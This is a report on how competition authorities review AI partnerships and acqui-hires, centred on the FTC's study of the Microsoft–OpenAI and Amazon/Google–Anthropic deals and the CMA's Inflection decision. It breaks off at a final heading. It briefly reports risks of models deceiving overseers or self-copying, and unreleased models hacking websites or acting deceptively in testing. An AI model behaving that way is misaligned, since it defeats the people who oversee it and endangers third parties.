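# Safety considerations in antitrust scrutiny of AI partnerships and vertical deals

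## How competition authorities review deals, and where safety could count

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids firms from agreeing not to compete, abusing a dominant position, or merging when the merger would seriously damage competition. Under the rules on mergers, known as merger control, a public authority can examine a deal, demand changes or try to stop it. Since 2023, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have applied these powers to the artificial intelligence industry, where many of the important deals are not ordinary takeovers. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power (mainly Microsoft, Amazon and Google), have invested billions of dollars in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They tied the money to contracts for computing power, licensing and distribution,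 and these combined deals are called partnerships. Other large companies have hired most of a startup's key staff and licensed its technology without buying the startup, which lawyers call an acqui-hire. Chipmakers have bought or tried to buy firms at other stages of the supply chain.

Many of the people who build frontier AI systems believe these systems could do great harm. So an authority that decides who may own or control a frontier lab may unintentionally affect how safe the technology is. Whether it may consider that effect depends on which questions it has the power to ask.

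### Who reviews a deal, and what they ask

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share responsibility for reviewing deals. To block a merger, either agency must prove its case in federal court or, at the FTC, in an in-house trial whose result the courts can review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes the decision itself, after a short first phase and, if that finds a problem, a much longer second phase. The European Commission does the same for large deals that affect several EU countries.

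All of them ask two questions, in the same order. Does merger law cover this deal? If it does, would the deal harm competition?

Whether merger law covers a deal is usually a formality for ordinary takeovers, but it has been much of the dispute over AI deals. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act covers purchases of shares or assets of almost any size. EU merger law covers only lasting changes of control, so it excludes minority stakes that bring no control. UK law falls between the two and can cover a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another's commercial policy, provided the deal also meets thresholds of turnover or market share. In its 2024 decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA first held that hiring a team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger, and only then assessed how the hiring affected competition.

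The US, UK and EU tests for harm to competition differ slightly in wording, and none mentions safety. US law forbids a deal whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The UK test is a "substantial lessening of competition", and in the first phase the CMA needs only a realistic prospect of one. The Commission asks whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition. In the Inflection decision, the CMA described its primary duty as promoting competition for the benefit of consumers. Anyone who wants it to consider anything else has to show a connection to competition or find another legal basis.

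### How a vertical deal can do harm

A merger between rivals removes a competitor, so the harm is easy to see. A vertical deal joins firms at different stages of supply, such as a cloud provider and an AI lab, without changing the number of competitors at either stage. The usual worry is foreclosure, meaning that the combined firm may use its control of an input or a channel to customers to shut out or weaken rivals.

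Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) describes how a firm that controls the computing power, data or expertise needed to build them could restrict other labs' access to these inputs. It might do so to keep those labs from building models that challenge its own or its partner's, or to protect a neighbouring business, such as search or office software, from products that a rival's model would make possible. When the CMA wrote the report, only a handful of developers could rely on their own computing power, so most depended on a potential rival or a rival's investor.

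Authorities generally test a foreclosure theory in three steps: whether the firm could restrict access, whether it would profit by doing so, and whether competition would suffer as a result. The middle step comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a cloud provider is entitled to a share *s* of one lab's profits and is thinking of cutting off another lab that rents its machines. It gives up profit *C* on the lost rentals. The lab it cuts off loses sales worth *V*. A fraction *d* of those sales moves to the partner lab, which keeps a margin *m* on each dollar. Cutting off the rival pays only if

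$$s \cdot d \cdot m \cdot V > C$$

In an illustrative case, the loss *C* is $100 million, sales *V* are $1 billion, 40% of those sales move to the partner, and the margin is 50%. A cloud provider that owned the whole lab would gain $200 million, more than its loss. One with a claim on 30% of the profits would gain $60 million, less than its loss. On this measure a partnership is less dangerous than a purchase. But contracts matter too. If the lab has promised to spend its growing income on the investor's cloud, the investor also earns cloud revenue from every customer who switches. Slower access to new chips, or a worse price, would also cost the cloud provider less than a complete refusal to deal.

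Nothing in this calculation turns on whether the excluded lab was careful or reckless.

### Two kinds of harm under one word

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, and those harms have little in common legally. A chatbot may give its user dangerous medical advice, or a fraudster may use a model to deceive a pensioner. Both are user harm, or close to it, because they fall on people who buy a product, use it, or deal with someone who does.

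Large-scale risk is different because it extends to people who are not the AI lab's customers, and they would be most of the victims if its model helped someone engineer an epidemic. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists what people usually mean by large-scale risk: models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission, and theft of a model by a hostile state or group.

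Competition law protects customers, so harm to users is clearly relevant to it. Its connection to large-scale risk is much weaker, and this difference affects each of the four ways safety could enter a case.

### Safety as a kind of quality

Firms compete on quality as well as price, and other things equal, a safer product is a better one. If a deal would remove the competitive pressure on a firm to make its product safe, an authority can count that as a loss of competition under existing law. Suppose two labs sell models to hospitals, and each keeps lowering its rate of dangerous errors because the other does. A cloud provider that bought one lab and cut the other off from the computing power it needs would harm competition on safety even if prices stayed the same.

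American law presumes that competition improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court listed safety, along with quality, service and durability, as a feature of a bargain that improves when buyers can choose among offers. The CMA takes a similar view in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report*, arguing that developers who face effective competition will improve "accuracy, reliability, and safety", and that healthy competition can encourage firms to innovate on safety.

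That is plausible for harms that buyers notice and dislike. A hospital will pay for fewer dosing errors. It is much less clear that buyers will pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, since they get almost none of the benefit. Felstead argues that competition between frontier labs may instead cause a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts back on precautions for fear that the others will ship first. Buyers also need a way to compare models. One of the CMA's respondents said that standardised benchmarks are necessary for effective competition but hard and expensive to build, and that firms may lack the incentive to build and share them. An authority that treats safety as quality will therefore tend to see the part of safety that customers can measure.

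### Safety as an efficiency

Merging firms often argue that their deal would bring benefits that outweigh or prevent any harm to competition, which lawyers call an efficiency claim. For example, a cloud provider buying a lab might say that one company controlling the chips, the model and the chatbot could spot misuse sooner and cut off the offender.

The *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* compares several ways of supplying a model. In a vertically integrated system, the developer has a high degree of control over the data and processes from training to final use, and understands them well. Integration closes two information gaps that arise when a separate company builds a product on a licensed model. That company depends on the developer for information about how the model was made, while the developer knows less about how the product will behave in a particular business.

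The legal conditions are strict, however. Under the DOJ and FTC's *Merger Guidelines* (2023), the firms must show that:

- they could not achieve the benefit without the merger;
- reliable evidence, independent of the firms' own predictions, verifies it;
- it would prevent the threatened loss of competition in the affected market, and do so within a short time;
- it does not come from imposing worse terms on the merged firm's trading partners.

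The 2023 guidelines still apply. The Global Legal Post reports that the FTC and DOJ under the second Trump administration decided to keep them, and that stability was a primary reason.

The misuse-monitoring claim would have trouble meeting most of the listed conditions. The two companies could probably share monitoring data under a contract, so the merger may not be necessary. It is also hard to verify in advance how many attacks better monitoring would prevent. For large-scale risk, the main obstacle is the requirement about competition. Even a proven fall in the chance of a catastrophe would not by itself make up for a rival lab's lost access to chips, for example, because it would not restore competition between labs. Claims about saving lives in medicine have faced the same conditions, and the FTC rejected one when the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought the cancer-test maker Grail.

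The UK rules are similar. The CMA's Merger Assessment Guidelines of 2021 accept efficiencies that strengthen rivalry in the affected market, provided they are timely, likely and sufficient to prevent the harm, depend on the merger, and benefit customers in the UK. The CMA may also weigh "relevant customer benefits", which include higher quality and greater innovation, when it decides whether to begin an in-depth investigation or which remedy to choose. These benefits need not repair the lost competition. A less dangerous chatbot would seem to qualify as higher quality, so this is probably the most natural place in UK merger law for a claim about user safety. A benefit to humanity in general would still have to reach customers in some recognisable form.

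### Safety as a reason to restrain competition

A bolder argument is that competition itself is dangerous and that the law should tolerate less of it. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered almost exactly this argument as applied to bridges and buildings.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from competitive bidding. Clients had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing fees, and an engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. When the U.S. government sued in 1972, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid low and skimp on the work, putting the public at risk. The trial court made no finding on whether that was true because it thought the answer made no difference, and the Supreme Court agreed.

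The Supreme Court started from the "rule of reason", the test for most agreements under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. Despite the name, courts applying the rule consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good policy, so a defendant could not argue otherwise in court, even if competition occasionally produced bad results. The justices called the Society's defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The danger that engineers' mistakes could kill people did not justify an exception, because cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill, and exempting dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute. An industry that believes it needs protection from competition should ask Congress, which had by then granted exemptions to farm cooperatives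 and insurers, among others.

Two limits on the ruling matter for AI. First, the Court objected to an agreement that bound a whole profession, and it said that a single seller may reasonably hold back until it understands a job. The ruling therefore does not threaten a lab that delays a model on its own initiative. Second, the Court noted in a footnote that lower courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. Joint testing of models for dangerous abilities might well qualify. An agreement among labs to stop training is much closer to the engineers' ban, because it limits what the parties produce.

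Although the case concerned an agreement between competitors, its logic also applies to mergers. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court had already refused to excuse an anticompetitive merger because of its wider social or economic benefits. A partnership is also a set of agreements, so section 1 can apply to it even where merger law cannot. A cloud provider therefore could not defend an exclusive contract with a lab by arguing that fewer serious competitors would make the AI race slower and safer.

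*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint, now in court, in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based it on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The statements may not amount to an agreement, but if they do, safety is a poor defence on its own under *Professional Engineers*.

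### Safety as a public interest

Some laws let a government decide a merger for reasons that have nothing to do with competition. In the UK, a minister can intervene on grounds set out in section 58 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*. They are:

- accurate presentation of news, free expression of opinion and a sufficient plurality of views in the news media;
- a sufficient plurality of owners of media companies, a wide range of high-quality broadcasting, and owners with a genuine commitment to broadcasting standards;
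- the stability of the UK financial system;
- the capability to combat public health emergencies and mitigate their effects.

AI safety is not one of the listed grounds on which a minister can intervene in a deal. If an overseas chipmaker bought a British lab and planned to close its safety team, a minister who objected could not rely on any ground that explicitly covers safety. The existing grounds might apply in a few narrow cases. Financial stability, for example, could plausibly extend to a deal that left most British banks dependent on one supplier's model.

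The list is easy to change, though, because the minister can add a ground by order, even for a case already under way. The government did this in October 2008, when it added financial stability during the banking crisis and then cleared Lloyds TSB's takeover of the bank HBOS despite the competition authority's concerns. A minister who wanted AI safety to count could add it without a new merger statute, and could then clear a harmful deal in the name of safety as well as block one.

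In the UK, national security used to be a section 58 ground. Since January 2022 it has been covered separately by the National Security and Investment Act, under which ministers decide rather than the CMA. The Act requires buyers to notify certain deals in some sectors, including AI. Concern that a model would reach a hostile state belongs under the Act, but concern that its owner would test it carelessly fits less well. EU law lets member states protect public security, media plurality and the soundness of financial firms. In the US, the Clayton Act has no general public-interest ground, and a separate committee reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security.

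### What the authorities have said about AI and safety

The CMA limited its role in AI safety early on. In March 2023 the British government had asked regulators to apply five principles to AI, the first of which was "safety, security and robustness". Two months later, in *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the document that launched its study of the market, the CMA said it would not focus on artificial general intelligence or "wider issues of AI alignment" (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), because other bodies were better placed to deal with them. The one safety question it kept was whether market incentives were leading to "accurate and safe foundation models" consistent with consumer protection law.

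The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, which announced the study's results that September, took the same position. It named false information and AI-enabled fraud as harms to consumers and left online safety and security out of scope. In its 2024 *AI Foundation Models Technical update report*, the CMA again described safety as "not directly within" its remit, though it wanted a say where safety policy affected competition. It worried that burdensome rules could leave only large firms able to comply, and it endorsed a House of Lords committee's call to make market competition an explicit aim of the government's AI policy. The CMA did not propose that merger control take account of large-scale risk.

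In their July 2024 *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, the heads of the four authorities (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) warned that a few companies might control chips, computing power, data and expertise, and that large firms might use partnerships to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". They promised to check that firms were not using investments to avoid merger enforcement. The statement does not contain the word "safety". Its nearest passage concerns interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together. The officials said they would closely scrutinise, but did not rule out, any claim that interoperability "requires sacrifices to privacy and security". A lab that cited safety as its reason for keeping rivals' products away from its model should probably expect the same scrutiny, although the statement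 does not say so.

Since then the American discussion has moved from mergers to cooperation between rivals. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024, and DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) describes the inquiry into a replacement that they opened in February 2026. TechFreedom (2026), an advocacy group, complained in its response that the old guidelines did not cover collaborations between firms that do not compete. Partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs partly fit that description.

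The labs' request for an exemption has gone badly so far. In September 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for such an exemption the week before (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). An October Law360 headline read *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation among competing AI firms fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. Such guidance could settle how far labs can cooperate on safety, but not how the FTC or the DOJ should treat a safety argument for or against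 a merger.

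## The FTC's study of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships

American companies must notify the FTC and the DOJ of certain large mergers and acquisitions before completing them. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not notify competition regulators of its investment in OpenAI in advance. By the end of 2023, the three largest partnerships between cloud providers and frontier labs involved billions of dollars, and outsiders knew about them mainly from press releases and news reports.

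In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies without accusing them of breaking the law. Fortune (2024) reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" at the expense of fair competition. Microsoft told VentureBeat that partnerships like its own were "promoting competition and accelerating innovation".

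The companies supplied material until September 2024. The main result is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff. It came out on 17 January, three days before Donald Trump returned to office.

### What the FTC asked for

The FTC sent each company five requests, which it called specifications:

1. The agreements themselves, and every strategic reason for the deal that the company had discussed.
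2. The company's influence over its partner, including any say in launching or discontinuing products, setting prices, granting access and hiring, along with regular meetings and board seats.
3. Studies prepared for senior managers of the deal's effects, for example on competition, on other firms and on the company's own investment plans.
4. Senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, restrictions on the partner, competition in cloud computing and generative AI, and willingness to supply other companies.
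5. Anything the company had given to any government body, American or foreign, that was looking into these subjects.

The FTC did not mention safety, testing or misuse in any of its requests. The request about influence comes closest, because it covers decisions to launch a product. If a cloud provider had pressed its lab to launch a model before testing was finished, an honest answer might have revealed it, but a company could also have answered with a list of meetings and board rights.

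The law did not require such a narrow list. Section 6(b) covers a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", which easily includes how a lab tests a model and who can delay its release. In September 2025 the FTC used the same power to ask companies how they protect children who talk to their chatbots. The staff said they kept the partnership requests few and narrow because the deals were changing quickly, but they gave no reason for leaving safety out.

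### Investment in return for cloud spending

The staff collected these figures from press reports and company announcements up to January 2025:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the lab promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
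| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. The labs had few alternatives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in April 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, so Amazon's whole investment might have paid for one.

The FTC staff call this arrangement circular spending, because the cloud provider invests in the lab, gets much of the money back as revenue, and keeps a stake. The provider also risks less than the headline figure. One provider noted internally that if its lab ran out of money, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. Another internal document listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among the reasons for a partnership. One company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud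 contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, while Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. OpenAI had also made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built solely for OpenAI.

### Access to models, staff and plans

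Besides a financial return, several partnerships gave the cloud provider access to the lab's models, designs and development methods, and in some cases the right to sell products based on them. All three providers were also building their own models at the time. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At one meeting, a provider's executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for both the partner's models and their own.

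Much of this knowledge passed between the companies through their employees. At least one partnership let employees spend most of their time embedded in the other company's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one provider could also see the text and other content that its partner's models produced. It planned to train its own models on these outputs and expected this to speed up its development.

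The providers also learned about their partners' businesses. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer counts for its partner's own service. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need.

Formal influence was more limited. At least one partnership gave the provider's executives a right to advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. The FTC must protect trade secrets, so the staff blacked out names and details and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term. Readers usually cannot tell which lab agreed to which terms, or which decisions a provider could influence.

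### The parity term

One of these anonymous terms directly affects the release of new models. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own service. According to the FTC staff, this meant the lab could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there.

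According to an internal document, one cloud provider's "core ask" for such terms was to receive models and updates at the same time as a competing channel. It also sought equal features, support, prices and marketing, and wanted the lab's sales staff to earn as much from a sale on its cloud as from one elsewhere. Simultaneous release mattered commercially because, if the newest model always appeared on the lab's own service two months early, the customers who cared most about having it would buy it there.

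The staff did not discuss how parity affects safety, so the rest of this subsection is analysis, not an FTC finding. Parity is most likely to conflict with staged release, in which a lab first gives a new model to a small group, watches for misuse, and widens access as it fixes problems.

Suppose a lab has built a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. It wants to offer the model only on its own service for six weeks, where its staff can watch for attacks and suspend accounts quickly, before releasing it through the partner's cloud, where the partner deals with the customers. That plan would breach a strict parity term. The lab could launch on both services together and give up the period of close observation. It could ask the partner to run the same limited release, but then the safety plan would need the partner's consent. Or it could test the model privately,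 if the contract does not count private testing as a launch.

However, parity does not force a lab to launch a model. A lab that thinks a model is too dangerous can keep it off both services. If the partner's cloud takes a month to prepare, parity may even delay the launch and leave more time for testing. The parity term limits where a lab can launch a model first, and perhaps also what the lab can do after launch. If a lab noticed abuse only among the cloud's customers, it might want to switch off a feature only there, but a requirement to offer equal features would rule that out.

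The practical effect of this depends on contract wording that the FTC did not publish. The staff mention no safety exception, but the contract may well have contained one.

### Safety questions the staff did not ask

Safety barely appears in the 40-page staff report. As technical background, the FTC staff explain that labs use human feedback to make models better "aligned" with people's preferences and try to reduce harm and errors. Only one passage connects safety with a partnership. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, an unidentified company spokesperson promised regular meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The same sentence mentions "our mission", so the speaker probably worked for OpenAI. The redacted passages may contain more about safety, but nothing in the requests or published findings suggests that they do.

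Yet several of the terms have an obvious bearing on large-scale risk. What follows is again analysis, and the FTC made no such findings.

**Model secrets.** Whoever steals a model can remove its safeguards and run it where the lab cannot see. Every extra company with access to a lab's designs, and every engineer who moves between the two firms, is another possible leak. But labs train their models on the cloud provider's machines anyway, and a large cloud provider may guard them better than a young lab could. To find out which effect is larger, the FTC could have asked:

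- who could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs;
- how the partners vetted embedded staff;
- who had to report a break-in, and to whom.

The FTC staff cited a 2023 Anthropic post on frontier model security, but only to support the point that models are valuable property.

Embedded engineers could spread safety methods between partners. If a lab finds a reliable way to stop its models from helping with weapons, an engineer who takes it to the cloud provider makes a second family of models safer. The same engineer also takes methods for making models more capable. One company hoped that visiting staff would speed up responses, improve fine-tuning (the later stage of training that adjusts a model's behaviour), support model training and research new designs. Of these, only fine-tuning has much to do with safety. It is similarly uncertain whether a model trained on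 a partner's outputs would learn to refuse dangerous requests as the original does, and the lab's tests of the original would provide little evidence about the new model.

Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, or an average of $800 million a year. At that rate, Anthropic would still have owed about $200 million for a three-month period if it had held back a finished model for that long. This creates some pressure to launch, but probably not much, because investors supplied much of the money and a lab can use the computing power it has promised to buy for safety tests as well as for training.

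A partner's right to continue the work without the lab looks like a more serious limit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Nadella had good reason to reassure customers and may have overstated those rights. But if his description was accurate, Microsoft could lawfully have continued work on a dangerous system even if OpenAI's board had decided to stop.

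A lab might want to leave its cloud provider because it has lost confidence in the provider's security, or because they disagree about which customers should have a model. Leaving would take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. Amazon and Google make chips that labs can rent only through their clouds, so a lab that has adapted its software to those chips must rewrite some of it to go elsewhere.

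The companies had probably written down the answers to some of these questions, and the FTC could have required them to hand those answers over. Probably no other part of the U.S. government could have compared all three partnerships as easily.

### Three areas to watch, and two dissents

The staff's concerns were about competition and appear in Section 5 of the report under the heading of areas to watch.

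They began with access to computing power and skilled engineers. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power. A provider with a stake in one lab might also have a reason to limit the computing power available to that lab's rivals. The earlier example of foreclosure shows how much the contracts add to that motive. In that example, a provider with a 30% claim on its lab's profits would lose $40 million overall by cutting off a rival, while the lab would make $400 million in new sales. If the lab spent a quarter of that on the provider's cloud, and the provider kept half as profit, the provider would gain another $50 million and come out $10 million ahead.

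The staff were also concerned that spending commitments, exclusivity and technical barriers might tie labs to one provider, and that providers might use a lab's confidential information to build competing products. One company warned that cloud providers might end up "cloning" their partners' research.

The FTC staff had documents from only five companies, and said that judging the effect on competition would require facts from others in the market. Their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their views were not necessarily those of the commissioners.

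Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, saw those caveats as a reason to leave out Section 5. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), he supported publishing the report because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those deals, and advised readers to skip Section 5 or "read it with tremendous skepticism". He also warned that the FTC "must not charge headlong to regulate AI", though he said it should stop large technology firms from controlling AI companies to protect themselves from competition.

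Ferguson is right that documents from five companies cannot show what happened to everyone else. Some of Section 5 is speculation, but it also contains the evidence on computing shortages and on OpenAI's slow move to Microsoft's cloud. His objection applies even more strongly to the safety questions above, because nobody collected evidence to answer them.

The other Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, came closer to discussing safety, though her concern was free speech. Cloud providers and labs had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop and deploy AI. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), which Ferguson joined, suggested that the FTC might one day examine whether contracts between such companies implemented terms meant to change consumer products "in ways that restrict free speech".

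Holyoak did not say which commitments she meant. The best known, which the White House announced in July 2023, included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft, neither of which has much to do with speech. But a contract that required a lab to filter a model's answers could serve safety and also look like censorship to a commissioner who shared Holyoak's concern. Only one commissioner suggested that the FTC look at how partnership contracts shape a model's behaviour, and that suggestion treated such terms as a possible harm.

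In a blog post published with the report, the FTC's technology staff listed six questions for future work, none of them about safety. The questions covered data advantages, the cost of switching chips, cloud contract terms, information sharing within the cloud providers, benefits to the providers' other cloud services, and whether providers steer customers towards their own models.

### What the FTC did next

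The FTC cannot use a 6(b) study to order changes to a contract, and every term described in this one stayed in place. However, the FTC had already begun a wider investigation of Microsoft that could lead to a lawsuit. Khan approved that investigation in late 2024, and staff continued it after Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025.

Nylen and colleagues reported that most of the questions in the FTC's first demand concerned Microsoft's software licences, and about a third concerned AI. The FTC asked what Microsoft had spent on training models and obtaining data since 2016. It was also examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after the OpenAI deal, which may have removed a competitor to OpenAI. And it was investigating whether the companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger review. If they had, that would bear on whether the law covers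 the deal, which is the first question in any merger case.

In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). By then the agency was focusing more on Microsoft's own products. It asked whether Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds, and how the company bundled AI and security software with them. The FTC had reached no final decision as of February, and the investigation still appeared to be open later that year, when Feiner wrote *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*. The press accounts discuss security as a product that Microsoft sells and do not mention the safety of OpenAI's models.

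The FTC eventually asked two of the five companies about safety, but under consumer protection law. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI labs and METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

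On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency planned to make top executives testify, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. In the preceding months, unreleased models had hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively in testing.

These demands cover much of what the partnership study left out, but the FTC is using them to look for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which is a different legal question. A lab that exaggerated its safeguards in its advertising is a much more obvious target than a contract that let a cloud provider influence when a model came out or gave the provider's engineers access to an unreleased one. Curi named only the two labs as recipients and reported that demands to other AI organisations would follow.

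## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

In March 2024, Microsoft made a deal with Inflection AI under which nearly all of the lab's staff moved to Microsoft, while Inflection remained an independent company. The labs in the FTC's study, by contrast, took money from a cloud provider and kept their staff. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection two years earlier. It trained its own foundation models, the latest of which was Inflection-2.5, and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a companion and confidante as well as a source of information.

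### What Microsoft paid for

The CMA identified five parts to the deal, which Microsoft announced on 19 March:

- Microsoft offered jobs to almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new organisation within the company, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
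- For a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged a credit line it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- For a transition period, some of the people who had moved would give Inflection technical support.

Microsoft also took over computing clusters that Inflection had apparently been using. The CMA removed the prices and headcounts from its published decision. Microsoft hired around 70 employees, according to Neowin's *There will be no EU investigation for Microsoft's acquisition of AI startup*. Press reports at the time put the payments at about $650 million, most of it for the licence.

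Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright made no sense. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The team it hired could go on building consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while what remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

### How a team became an "enterprise"

Under UK law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The statute defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company. But merger law is not supposed to cover every purchase of equipment or every new recruit, and the UK Supreme Court set the limit in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. A firm acquires an enterprise, rather than "bare assets", if the assets' previous use together in a business gives it something more than it could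 have got by buying assets and hiring staff on the open market.

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The licence, it said, was meant to protect the new hires from being sued for using what they knew. Inflection still owned Pi, and its former staff were working on Copilot.

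The CMA looked at the substance of the deal instead. It reasoned that models and chatbots go out of date quickly unless people with the right expertise keep developing them, so the core of such a business is its development team. This team arrived with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which Microsoft could not have obtained by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. The team continued at least its consumer work at Microsoft. The job offers were also less independent of one another than they looked, because Microsoft made them only after Inflection had signed the waiver. Inflection needed the support agreement so that its former employees could help its new ones.

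The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence or the clusters. A company therefore cannot avoid UK merger control by hiring a lab's people instead of buying its shares, at least if it takes a whole working team. A few researchers changing jobs would presumably still count as recruitment. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* describes a similar 2024 deal, between Amazon and the startup Adept, that led three US senators to call for an investigation.

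A deal must also be big enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA used the share of supply test instead. Under this test, the merging firms must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and the deal must increase their share. The CMA counted visits from the UK to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024. Copilot and Pi each had 5% or less, far short of 25% together. ChatGPT had 60–70%, and the CMA counted it as Microsoft's, on the basis that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. So the CMA could review the hiring of Inflection's team only because of Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, which the CMA was still investigating at the time.

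The figures left out phone apps and smaller chatbots. The smaller chatbots, at least, could hardly have changed the answer. If Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection had 60% of visits to the 14 sites, the smaller chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 sites combined to bring that share down to 25%.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

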